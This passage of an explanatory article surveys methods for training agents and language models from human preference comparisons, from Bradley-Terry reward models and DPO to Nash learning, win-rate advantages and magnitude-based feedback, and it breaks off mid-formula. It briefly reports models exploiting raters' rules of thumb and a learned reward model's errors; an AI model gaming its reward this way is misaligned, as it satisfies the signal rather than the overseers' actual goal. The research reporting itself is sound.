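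The researchers also changed the Bradley-Terry formula. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, which caps any preference at 95%. The plain formula converts a 95% preference into a reward gap of 2.9, and the modified one into an infinite gap. The estimated gap therefore depends on what the researcher assumes about mistakes.

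The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. For most tasks the raters were contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and averaged three to five seconds per comparison. Each robotics task used 700 human answers and each game used 5,500, which took people between half an hour and five hours. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

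On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also ran the method with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, human answers were between half as useful as the program's and equally useful. On a task with a four-legged robot, they were more useful, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success.

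The Atari results were mixed. Agents trained on the program's answers matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, but never in SpaceInvaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. With human feedback, the agent failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the agent trained on the game's score because the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

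These results show that comparisons can convey a goal to an agent, but they are weaker evidence that comparisons uncover a value in the rater's mind, because the instructions told contractors in some detail what to value. For a one-legged hopping robot, contractors were told to judge first how far it moved to the right, and to consider its height only to break a near tie. The researchers avoided this problem in their own demonstrations, where they taught the same robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour and without a formula for a good backflip. But nobody could measure how closely the agent matched the hidden reward, since there was no true reward to check it against.

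The method also needed new human comparisons throughout training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, it captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies.

### Predicting scores instead

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons directly against scores. They replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip and trained the reward model to predict that total with a squared-error loss. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. On the Atari games, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

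The researchers' explanation is that rewards in the robotics tasks varied widely in size, which makes them hard for a network to predict. Suppose most clips have totals between 0 and 10, and a few have totals near 1,000. An error of 5% on a large total is 50 points and adds 2,500 to the squared error, while confusing a clip worth 2 with one worth 8 adds only 36. Training therefore concentrates on the large totals. A comparison, by contrast, records only which clip is better. In the Atari games the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the network effectively had to predict only their sign and the problem did not arise. They point out that clipping rewards would not suit the robotics tasks, where the relative sizes of rewards matter for learning.

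This is good evidence that comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from. It does not test whether people compare better than they score, because a program supplied both the comparisons and the scores, without error. It also tests only one way to use scores, and rescaling them or using a different loss might have narrowed the gap. Christiano and colleagues did say they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and that this was their main reason for using comparisons, but they reported it as an impression, without measurements.

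### The move to language models

A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added expert demonstrations to the comparisons, which helped in games such as Montezuma's Revenge where an agent has to explore a lot before it scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. It achieved good results with 5,000 comparisons when the task was to continue a passage in a given style. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters liked these summaries, but the team suspected that the model was exploiting the raters' simple rules of thumb. The hidden reward that people apply when they judge quickly may therefore differ from the one they would apply with more time.

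The best-known early result came from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also learned from written demonstrations, so comparisons were not the only cause. Raters ranked several answers to each prompt. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the training treated each ranking as a set of pairs, so a ranking of four answers counted as six comparisons.

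Work on language models also added a penalty to the training goal. The policy is trained to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what raters compared.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, removes the separate reward model. It uses the fact that, for any reward r, the best policy under this penalty has an exact formula. Turning the formula around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

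r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the trained policy, π₀ is the original model and c(x) depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss can train the policy directly. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, the implied reward gap is 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance that the first response is preferred. In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as the usual two-stage method on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. The hidden reward is still there, as they acknowledge in their subtitle by calling the language model "secretly a reward model".

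### How much harder comparisons make the problem

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) asked whether learning from comparisons is fundamentally harder than learning from rewards, since comparisons carry less information. They proved that if preferences follow a model such as Bradley-Terry, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem with little overhead.

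Their proof places a program between the algorithm and the human judge. The program keeps one fixed reference trajectory and a list of all the reward functions still consistent with the judge's answers. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the program calculates how far above or below the reference each function on the list puts it. If the functions nearly agree, the program returns that difference without consulting the judge. Otherwise, it has the judge compare the trajectory with the reference many times and converts the proportion of wins into a difference in reward. For example, if the new trajectory wins 73 of 100 comparisons, its reward is about 1 more than the reference's. The program returns this difference and removes the functions that do not fit it from the list.

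The algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than it would with true rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in them. The number of comparisons does not grow with the amount of experience either. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

d² / (α²g²),

where d measures how varied the possible reward functions are, g is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns gaps into probabilities.

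The slope can make this number very large. If the total rewards of two trajectories never differ by more than 1, then 1/α² is about 26. If they can differ by 5, it is about 22,600, because the logistic curve flattens out. A gap of 5 means a preference of 99.3% and a gap of 6 means one of 99.8%, and telling these apart takes a great many answers. The formula is an upper limit, and a real task may need far fewer comparisons, but "small extra cost" describes the amount of experience the agent needs better than the number of comparisons the judge has to make.

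The method also assumes that a judge who sees the same pair many times answers independently each time. A person may remember the last answer and repeat it. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about extending their method to rankings, because they find it improbable that one person would rank many copies of the same two items independently.

More recently, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, studied an agent that never observes a reward. In each round, it runs two policies from the same starting point and learns only which run the judge preferred. Its regret is the total shortfall in expected return compared with always using the best policy. They proved that, with high probability, the regret after K rounds grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The algorithm runs in polynomial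 time.

The proof requires rewards and transitions to vary smoothly, so that the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The guarantee is stronger for smoother problems. At a moderate level of smoothness, where the parameter β_p in the bound equals 3, the regret grows at most like K to the power 5/6. Halving the bound on the average shortfall then takes 64 times as many rounds. The result shows that one comparison per round is enough in the long run, but it gives little indication of how many comparisons an agent would need in practice.

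### The assumption behind these results

All these guarantees depend on the assumption that the chance a judge prefers one trajectory to another is a known, increasing function of the difference between their total hidden rewards. Pavlovic and colleagues assume the logistic function, and Wang and colleagues allow other known functions that never become flat.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify without these conditions. This can happen if the judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward, however small the difference, which makes the curve a step. It can also happen if the curve is unknown, even when it must be one of two candidates. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. The logistic curve places B about 74.7% of the way up from C to A, and Thurstone's bell curve places it at about 72.9%. A policy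 that produces A with a probability of 74% and C otherwise is then worse than always producing B on the logistic curve, but better on Thurstone's. The two models fit most data almost equally well, so the comparisons may not settle which policy is better. Choosing the wrong policy would lose little reward in this example, but nothing guarantees that real judges follow either curve.

The assumption that judges add up rewards is also disputed. Some researchers think people instead judge a clip by how good the agent's decisions were. Wang and colleagues themselves call the assumptions strong, noting that in some experiments people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of hidden values can produce.

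## The view that the comparisons themselves should be optimised

Some researchers argue for dropping the hidden reward because no set of hidden values can explain cyclic preferences. They train the policy to win comparisons, without assuming that the judge's answers reflect any underlying reward.

### Where cycles come from

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each of its members is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people and three responses. The first person ranks them C > A > B, the second B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model trained on pooled answers may therefore have to fit cyclic preferences.

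Policies can also form a cycle when a single judge assigns each outcome a fixed value. In another of their examples, the outcomes are the numbers 1 to 9 and the judge always prefers the higher one. One policy produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second produces 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. This cycle is not evidence against a hidden reward. All three policies produce 5 on average, so an agent maximising expected reward would be indifferent between them.

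### A mix that no rival beats

Suppose a group of raters compares three responses, and each entry below shows how often the row response beats the column response.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% |

If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives B and C the same value and puts A 0.41 above them. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but A actually wins only 40% of the time. A policy that maximised this reward would always produce A, and would usually lose to one that always produced C.

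A policy that mixes the three responses can avoid this. Against A, the mix gains 10 points over an even chance whenever it produces C and loses 30 whenever it produces B. To break even, it must produce C three times as often as B. Against B, it gains 30 points with A and loses 20 with C, so it must produce two As for every three Cs. The shares are therefore

A: 1/3, B: 1/6, C: 1/2.

Against C, the mix gains 20 points when it uses B and loses 10 when it uses A, and these also balance when weighted by their shares. No single response or other mix beats it more than half the time. C gets the largest share because it is the only response that beats A, the strongest of the three overall.

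In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) used the name "von Neumann winner" for a mix of responses that at least breaks even against any other response or mix. They treat the comparison as a game in which two players each choose a response and the judge picks the winner. Because the game is the same for both players, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mix exists for any table of win probabilities, with or without cycles. If one response beats every other, the von Neumann winner is that response alone.

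Supporters also argue that the mix is fairer to a divided group. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes two options that each please half of the raters. Because of chance errors in the data, a reward model will score one slightly higher, and a policy trained on it will choose that option almost every time. Mixing spreads the disappointment more evenly but doesn't reduce it, since each user still receives a response at random. A policy that could tell which users prefer which option would serve both halves better.

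Another argument is that the fitted reward depends on which responses raters happened to compare. Munos and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the preferences exactly. In the table above, equal numbers of comparisons put A on top. But if nearly every response in the data is C, the model mainly learns that B beats C and C beats A, which puts B on top. A team that kept retraining its reward model on fresh responses could therefore find each of the three on top in turn. A model that predicts the winner of each pair does not have this problem in principle, though with limited data it will be less accurate on pairs unlike those it has seen.

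### From search engines to language models

Dudík and colleagues were interested in search engines, where users' behaviour shows which of two rankings is better more reliably than it shows how good either one is. Their learner receives some information about the user or the query, chooses two actions and observes only which one won. Their simplest algorithm runs two copies of a standard learning program against each other, giving the winner +1 and the loser −1 after each round. The average of one copy's policies over all rounds approaches the von Neumann winner, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

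This algorithm needs time and memory proportional to the number of possible policies, which is usually enormous. Two others in the paper avoid this by calling an ordinary classification program, but they learn more slowly. Combining efficiency with the best possible learning rate remained an open problem until *Efficient and optimal algorithms for contextual dueling bandits under realizability* gave an algorithm that achieves both, provided that the true preferences belong to a known family.

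Dudík and colleagues also looked at how often cycles matter, using 136 ways of ranking search results and simulated users. The more rankings they compared, the less often a single one beat all the others. But in over a million samples, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five rankings, and in the vast majority it used one or three.

Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The method is called Nash learning after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

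A policy that trains only against its latest version can go round in circles, as one that mostly produces A learns to produce C, then B, then A again. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, therefore uses an opponent π̃ that blends the current policy with the original model. Each step changes the probability of a response y to

π_new(y) ∝ π̃(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π̃)),

where η is the step size and P is the preference model's prediction. Responses that often beat the opponent become more likely. Munos and colleagues proved that for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, the latest version converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. Many earlier methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large language model.

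Munos and colleagues tested several versions on text summarisation, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The best one used an opponent close to the current policy and beat an RLHF model 60% of the time. The policy trained by pure self-play beat the RLHF model in 49% of comparisons, and the one trained against the fixed original model did so in only 15%. That last policy was also worse than the others at beating the original model, even though it was trained to do so, so some of these differences probably reflect how well the training went. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they say the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is superior.

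Swamy and colleagues showed that the game needs only one player. If two copies of a learning program start with the same policy, each faces the same opponent and makes the same update, so they remain identical. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), samples several trajectories from one policy, has a judge compare them, and rewards each trajectory with the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train the policy on these rewards.

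In simulated control tasks where the preferences followed a single reward, SPO learned from fewer samples than methods that train a reward model. It learned about as well when some answers were random. It also handled a rule that no sum of rewards can express, namely to do as well as possible in the first three quarters of a run without exceeding a limit in the last quarter. When the researchers combined several groups of simulated raters so that their preferences formed a cycle, SPO found the right mix of behaviours, while the reward-model method always settled on a single one.

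Recent work extends the approach. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash training to image generators, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that another algorithm's latest policy converges. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples several responses to a prompt, compares them in pairs and calculates the best mix among them, without changing the model.

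### Win rates within a group

Much current training of language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt, and each receives a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the responses that scored above the average more likely.

That division can turn tiny differences into strong signals. Scores of 8.02, 8.01, 8.00 and 7.99 lead to exactly the same update as scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2. If the small differences are noise, the model learns from it. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) found in *ODRPO* that scores from language-model judges vary with the wording of the prompt and with random sampling, and that this can corrupt GRPO's signal. Their remedy keeps the scores but breaks them down into ordered levels.

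Other methods replace the score with a win rate, the share of the other responses in the group that a response beats. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) lists Pref-GRPO (2025) for image generation, ArenaRL (2026) for language-model agents and Tournament-GRPO (2026) for long-form writing. Win rates can still exaggerate small differences, because four responses in a strict order have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 however close they are in quality. They help only if the judge declares a tie between nearly equal responses, or sometimes prefers one and sometimes the other.

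### Credit for single steps

All three methods give one value to a whole response or trajectory. In a long task, that value doesn't show which actions helped. Yu's method also compares trajectories at intermediate points, and it needs neither a reward nor a reward model.

A group of trajectories, eight in the experiments, starts from the same state. At time t, a judge compares each pair of trajectories that are still running on what happens from that point on. The label c is +1 if the first does better, −1 if it does worse and 0 for a tie. The advantage, the number that tells training how strongly to encourage an action, is the average label:

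advantage of i at time t = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ c(i, j),

where n is the number of trajectories still running and the sum covers the other n − 1. A trajectory that beats five others, ties with one and loses to one gets (5 − 1)/7, or 0.57.

By time t the trajectories may be in very different situations. A spacecraft that is already close to the landing pad will probably do better than one that is tumbling, whatever each does next. Yu therefore adds a critic, a model that learns from the same labels to predict the comparison from the two states alone, and subtracts its prediction from the label. If the critic gives a trajectory an 80% chance of winning, its expected label is 0.6, so a win counts for only 0.4 and a loss for −1.6. The critic uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so the method does use a hidden value, but only for this correction. Yu proved that the correction doesn't change the expected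 update, as long as the critic has learned only from earlier data.

Yu's main theorem describes what the basic method optimises. Ordinary policy gradient methods weight each action by its reward-to-go G, the sum of the rewards that follow it. In the expected update here, this weight becomes

c_t · u_t(G),

where u_t(G) is the chance that G beats the reward-to-go of a random trajectory still running at time t, minus the chance that it loses. The factor c_t is the chance that there is any opponent left. If only 10% of trajectories last until time t, a group of eight gives c_t = 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52, so late steps count for less.

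In a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result, the update ranks actions by their true values if the policy's later choices are also fixed. The best policy is then stable, and a policy with a better action available tends to move towards that action. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy. Across 300 small random problems, the update put 2% of action pairs in the wrong order when later choices were random.

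### Which errors do damage

The theory also predicts which mistakes by the judge matter. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, however clear the comparison, the expected signal halves while its random variation stays as large as before. Errors on nearly tied pairs do less harm because clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. A judge that favours whichever item comes first adds variation but doesn't change the expected update, provided the order is independent of the actions.

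Yu tested this on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, with about 25% of the labels wrong for each type of error. Without errors, the average final return was 262. It fell to 70 with independent errors, but only to 258 with errors near ties and to 250 with a bias towards the first item. The version with a critic stayed close to 260 throughout. Results were less clear on Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum must swing upwards. The critic version's return fell from −86 to −142 with a bias towards the first item, mostly because one of its ten runs failed.

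### Comparisons against rewards

Yu ran the main experiments in six simulated environments, with at least ten runs for each main claim, and wrote down the tests and decision rules beforehand. A program produced the labels from the true return. The table gives average final returns in four of the environments, and higher is better.

| Task | Comparisons | Comparisons with critic | Reward model from the same comparisons | GRPO with true rewards | PPO with true rewards |
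|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 252 | 235 |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −208 | −129 | −82 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 1,914 | 1,761 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 1,622 | 4,488 |

PPO is a standard algorithm with a critic that predicts future rewards. Its LunarLander figure comes from longer training, and its Acrobot figure comes from only five runs.

The fairest test of how much performance is lost by using comparisons is against GRPO with true rewards, which gives credit at the same steps and has no critic. None of the differences between the two methods was significant. On LunarLander, the results were consistent enough to establish that the methods are equivalent to within 10%, but in the other environments the runs varied too much to tell.

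The reward model learned from the same comparisons and then trained a policy with PPO. It was significantly worse on LunarLander, where its step-by-step rewards explained only about 70% of the comparisons. Neither approach was clearly better on the other tasks. SPO, which credits whole trajectories, did well on Hopper (2,564) but poorly on LunarLander (102). In a sixth environment, a small maze with a locked door, Yu's method succeeded in every run, and SPO learned 22% more slowly.

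On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO with true rewards did about three times as well as learning from comparisons alone and twice as well as comparisons with a critic. Reward magnitudes alone don't explain the gap, because GRPO also had them and reached only 1,622. PPO's critic evidently matters a great deal. But the reward-model method also used PPO and reached only about half of PPO's result with true rewards, even though its model predicted 99% of the comparisons correctly. This suggests that the true rewards carried useful information that the learned ones lacked.

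One variant used only a learned model to supply the advantage. It improved quickly on HalfCheetah and then declined, ending at 798, because the policy exploited the model's errors. Yu concludes that the advantage should always include the observed comparison.

The method also doesn't need every label. On HalfCheetah, comparing all pairs at every tenth step used 10% of the labels and kept 99% of the performance. Comparing one random opponent at every step used 15% and kept 81%. The critic version kept 77% and 69% under the same two schemes.

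Yu acknowledges that a program with access to the true reward produced all these labels. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can work without reward magnitudes, but not that it works on tasks where nobody can write a reward.

### A language model as the judge

For a more realistic test, Yu asked two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, to judge written descriptions of LunarLander runs. Flash-Lite agreed with the true return on 57% of pairs when it scored each description from 0 to 10, and on 64% when it ranked them. Flash agreed on 55% when scoring and 66% when ranking. Its scores clustered at 0 and 9, so half of the pairs were tied.

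The reward caused some of the remaining disagreement. When one craft had come to rest and the other had reached the time limit, the judges' choices matched the reward on only 62–66% of pairs. In 76% of the runs that reached the limit, the craft was already standing still on both legs. It received no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly, but the written goal didn't include a requirement that the engines be off.

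Yu then trained policies on a task that also required the craft to finish on the left half of the pad. The original reward doesn't include this requirement, but the judge, Flash-Lite, received it in plain language.

| Training signal | Runs that landed | Finished on the left, of runs that did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward (PPO) | 81% | 52% |
| True objective (PPO) | 71% | 67% |
| Error-free comparisons | 92% | 80% |
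| Comparisons by the language model | 27% | 99% |

The policy learned the requirement from the judge in all five runs, but it landed much less often. In an earlier attempt, every run had crashed. The judge had passed a test on left and right landings, but nearly every comparison early in training is between two crashes, and the descriptions left out the speed of impact. Adding it helped, though the judge was still close to chance on crashes of similar severity. Errors near ties may not change the expected update, but they hurt training when almost all the early comparisons are near ties.

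### Winning often and losing badly

The main objection to optimising comparisons is that a policy can win most of them and still be worse on average. Yu gives a simple example. One action always yields 0. The other yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, so its average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1.

The second action wins 90% of the comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it, and it is also the von Neumann winner. Changing the −20 to −20,000 would make no difference, because each loss counts once, whatever its size. The chemotherapy study had the same weakness when it counted a death as one lost comparison.

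In a simulated version of this problem, training on comparisons led to the wrong action in all 20 runs. So did GRPO, even though it was given the true rewards, because it divides them by their spread. Only a method that used the rewards without rescaling them led to the correct action. But when Yu multiplied every reward by 1,000 in another test, that method found the best action in only 14 of 20 runs, while training on comparisons found it in all 20. Comparisons ignore the size of rewards, which protects against bad scaling but also hides rare disasters.

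Defenders can reply that the conflict disappears in deterministic tasks. If each action has one fixed outcome, the action with the highest reward wins every comparison with a worse one, so winning comparisons also maximises reward. Wang and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy when the environment is deterministic and a hidden reward explains the judge's answers. Writing a response fits this description fairly well because the judge sees the finished text, but it fits less well when the quality of the response depends on later events, as with code that fails only on rare inputs.

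The reply also depends on the policy being free to choose the best response. Munos and colleagues give an example where it isn't. Three responses have hidden values of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge perfectly. The policy can't produce the second response without producing the first twice as often. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an average value of 0.73, while always producing the third gives 0.69, but the third wins 50.5% of comparisons against the mix. Munos and colleagues treat this as an argument for optimising preferences, although anyone who takes the hidden values seriously would choose the mix. They add that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can restrict a policy similarly.

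## The view that feedback must say how much better

Some researchers blame the data when a policy wins most comparisons but does worse on average. They argue that no training method can make up for feedback that leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, and that raters should report this directly.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two language models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes on a medical question. On the other two prompts, model B's answers are slightly better written.

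| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

Model B wins two of the three comparisons, so a method that counts wins chooses B, even though A has the higher total value, 100 to 0.4.

Ordinary training involves trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The comparisons contained no information about which of those examples mattered most.

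### Why no algorithm can solve the problem

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm can find the best available model for every possible preference if its only data are comparisons between responses to the same prompt, no matter how many comparisons it has.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 on the second. Imagine two developers who agree about every pair of responses to either prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both would label any set of comparisons the same way, so an algorithm would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

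A related result shows what the comparisons lack. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a developer's preferences over models are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, continuity and independence, which are standard in decision theory. The developer then ranks models by their total expected reward across prompts, for some reward r(x, y) that depends on the prompt x and the response y. The only relabelling that always preserves this ranking is

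r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b can differ from prompt to prompt, but the factor a must be the same for all of them. Comparisons within a prompt can't ensure this because they provide no common unit across prompts. If the medical improvement were worth 0.1 instead of 100, raters would still prefer the same answer to each prompt, but model B would now be better overall, by 0.4 to 0.1.

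The Bradley-Terry model provides a unit for how much better one answer is than another by assuming that people choose more consistently when the gap is larger. But people may choose almost unanimously even when the answers differ only by a spelling mistake.

The theorem is weak in two respects. It shows that some preferences will defeat any given algorithm, but not whether typical preferences do. It also doesn't establish how much value a developer would lose.

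### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the common unit. A rater picks the better of two responses and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If w is that amount, y′ the better response and y the worse one, the reward model minimises

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

With enough data on how much better one response is than another, covering every prompt and response, the model with the highest average reward is the one the developer prefers. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO to use this data and called the result CDPO. DPO pushes the implied reward gap between two responses in the right direction, and CDPO also tries to match the gap to the amount stated in the feedback.

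The researchers hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The response pairs came from an Anthropic data set and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The raters reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time each judgement took. To put raters on a similar scale, the researchers divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. They also collected some judgements without using money, by setting one reference improvement to 1 and asking raters to value the others relative to it.

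Two examples suggest that the values reflect how much better one response is than the other. In a pair with a value of 6.34, the prompt was about common data structures, and the worse response was only "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error. A pair with a value of 0.13 contained two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of them more formal and informative. Several raters judged a small separate set and agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

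The researchers then checked how well each method predicted the amounts for pairs it had not trained on. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92% lower than DPO's. This is some evidence that the amounts contain information that a Bradley-Terry fit misses. But the test favours CDPO, because CDPO was trained to minimise this error and DPO was trained without the amounts. A method can also reduce its squared error by making cautious predictions, without learning which improvements matter.

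Another reason Whitfill and Slocum give for doubting the Bradley-Terry model is that the amounts did not follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the model describes how answers vary when people judge a single pair, not how the gaps are distributed across different pairs.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested whether the amounts help to choose between models. Raters compared responses to three prompts and also stated amounts for them. They then said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed only on those prompts. CDPO favoured a model the rater liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

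The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, counting either choice as right when the rater was indifferent. The amounts therefore helped a great deal when they changed the decision, but they did not change it in the other 353 cases. The measured advantage may be somewhat too large, because the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

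In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters. CDPO received the exact difference in reward between two responses, and DPO received only which one was higher. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter language model. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with a large difference in reward. This shows how useful exact magnitudes can be, but people can't supply them without error.

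The third experiment used the real amounts. The first four rows show how often each trained model ranked two held-out responses in the same order as the rater. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the differences into substance and style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
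| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO traded accuracy on style for accuracy on substance. But both models ranked pairs barely better than chance and lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten. Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this experiment, and the results depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a weaker penalty, CDPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With a stronger one, both fell to 34%.

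Using money also requires assumptions, because the raters stated amounts but never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. If a rater exaggerates every amount by the same factor, dividing by that rater's standard deviation removes the exaggeration. This doesn't help if the rater exaggerates only some amounts, for example by naming a high price for a safety fix because that seems the responsible answer.

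The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is five times as valuable as one worth $1. This is reasonable for small sums but doubtful for serious harms, because what people would pay to avoid them also depends on what they can afford. Rescaling each rater's dollar amounts reduces the influence of wealth, but it gives the same weight to a rater who cares deeply about every answer and one who hardly cares about any.

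### An election among strategies

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, quantify how much value a method can lose by relying on order. (This is a different Zhao from the one who led the chemotherapy study.) They describe a language model as a collection of strategies learned during initial training on large amounts of text. Later training mainly changes which strategy the model uses for which query. The model can't distinguish all queries in advance. For example, it may be unable to tell whether a mathematics problem contains a trap, so it has to use the same strategy for many different problems.

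Choosing a strategy from comparisons then resembles an election. The strategies are the candidates and the queries are the voters, since each query yields a ranking of the strategies by how well they answer it. The problem arises even if every rater has the same preferences, so it is different from disagreement between people.

The usual reward model corresponds to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If a Bradley-Terry reward model has unlimited data and can give every response any value, then at the best fit its predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the model ranks responses by how often they beat a random rival, which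 is their Borda score.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which this rule picks the wrong strategy. The following table illustrates it with made-up numbers that fit their description.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

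Strategy C has the highest total value, but A wins the Borda count. Political scientists call an option like C a compromise candidate. It comes second on every query, but the rankings don't show that it is a close second on the first two and far better than A on the third.

Other voting rules may choose correctly here, but Zhao and colleagues proved that every rule has cases of its own. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which the trained model falls short of the best attainable one by a factor of at least

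constant × √m,

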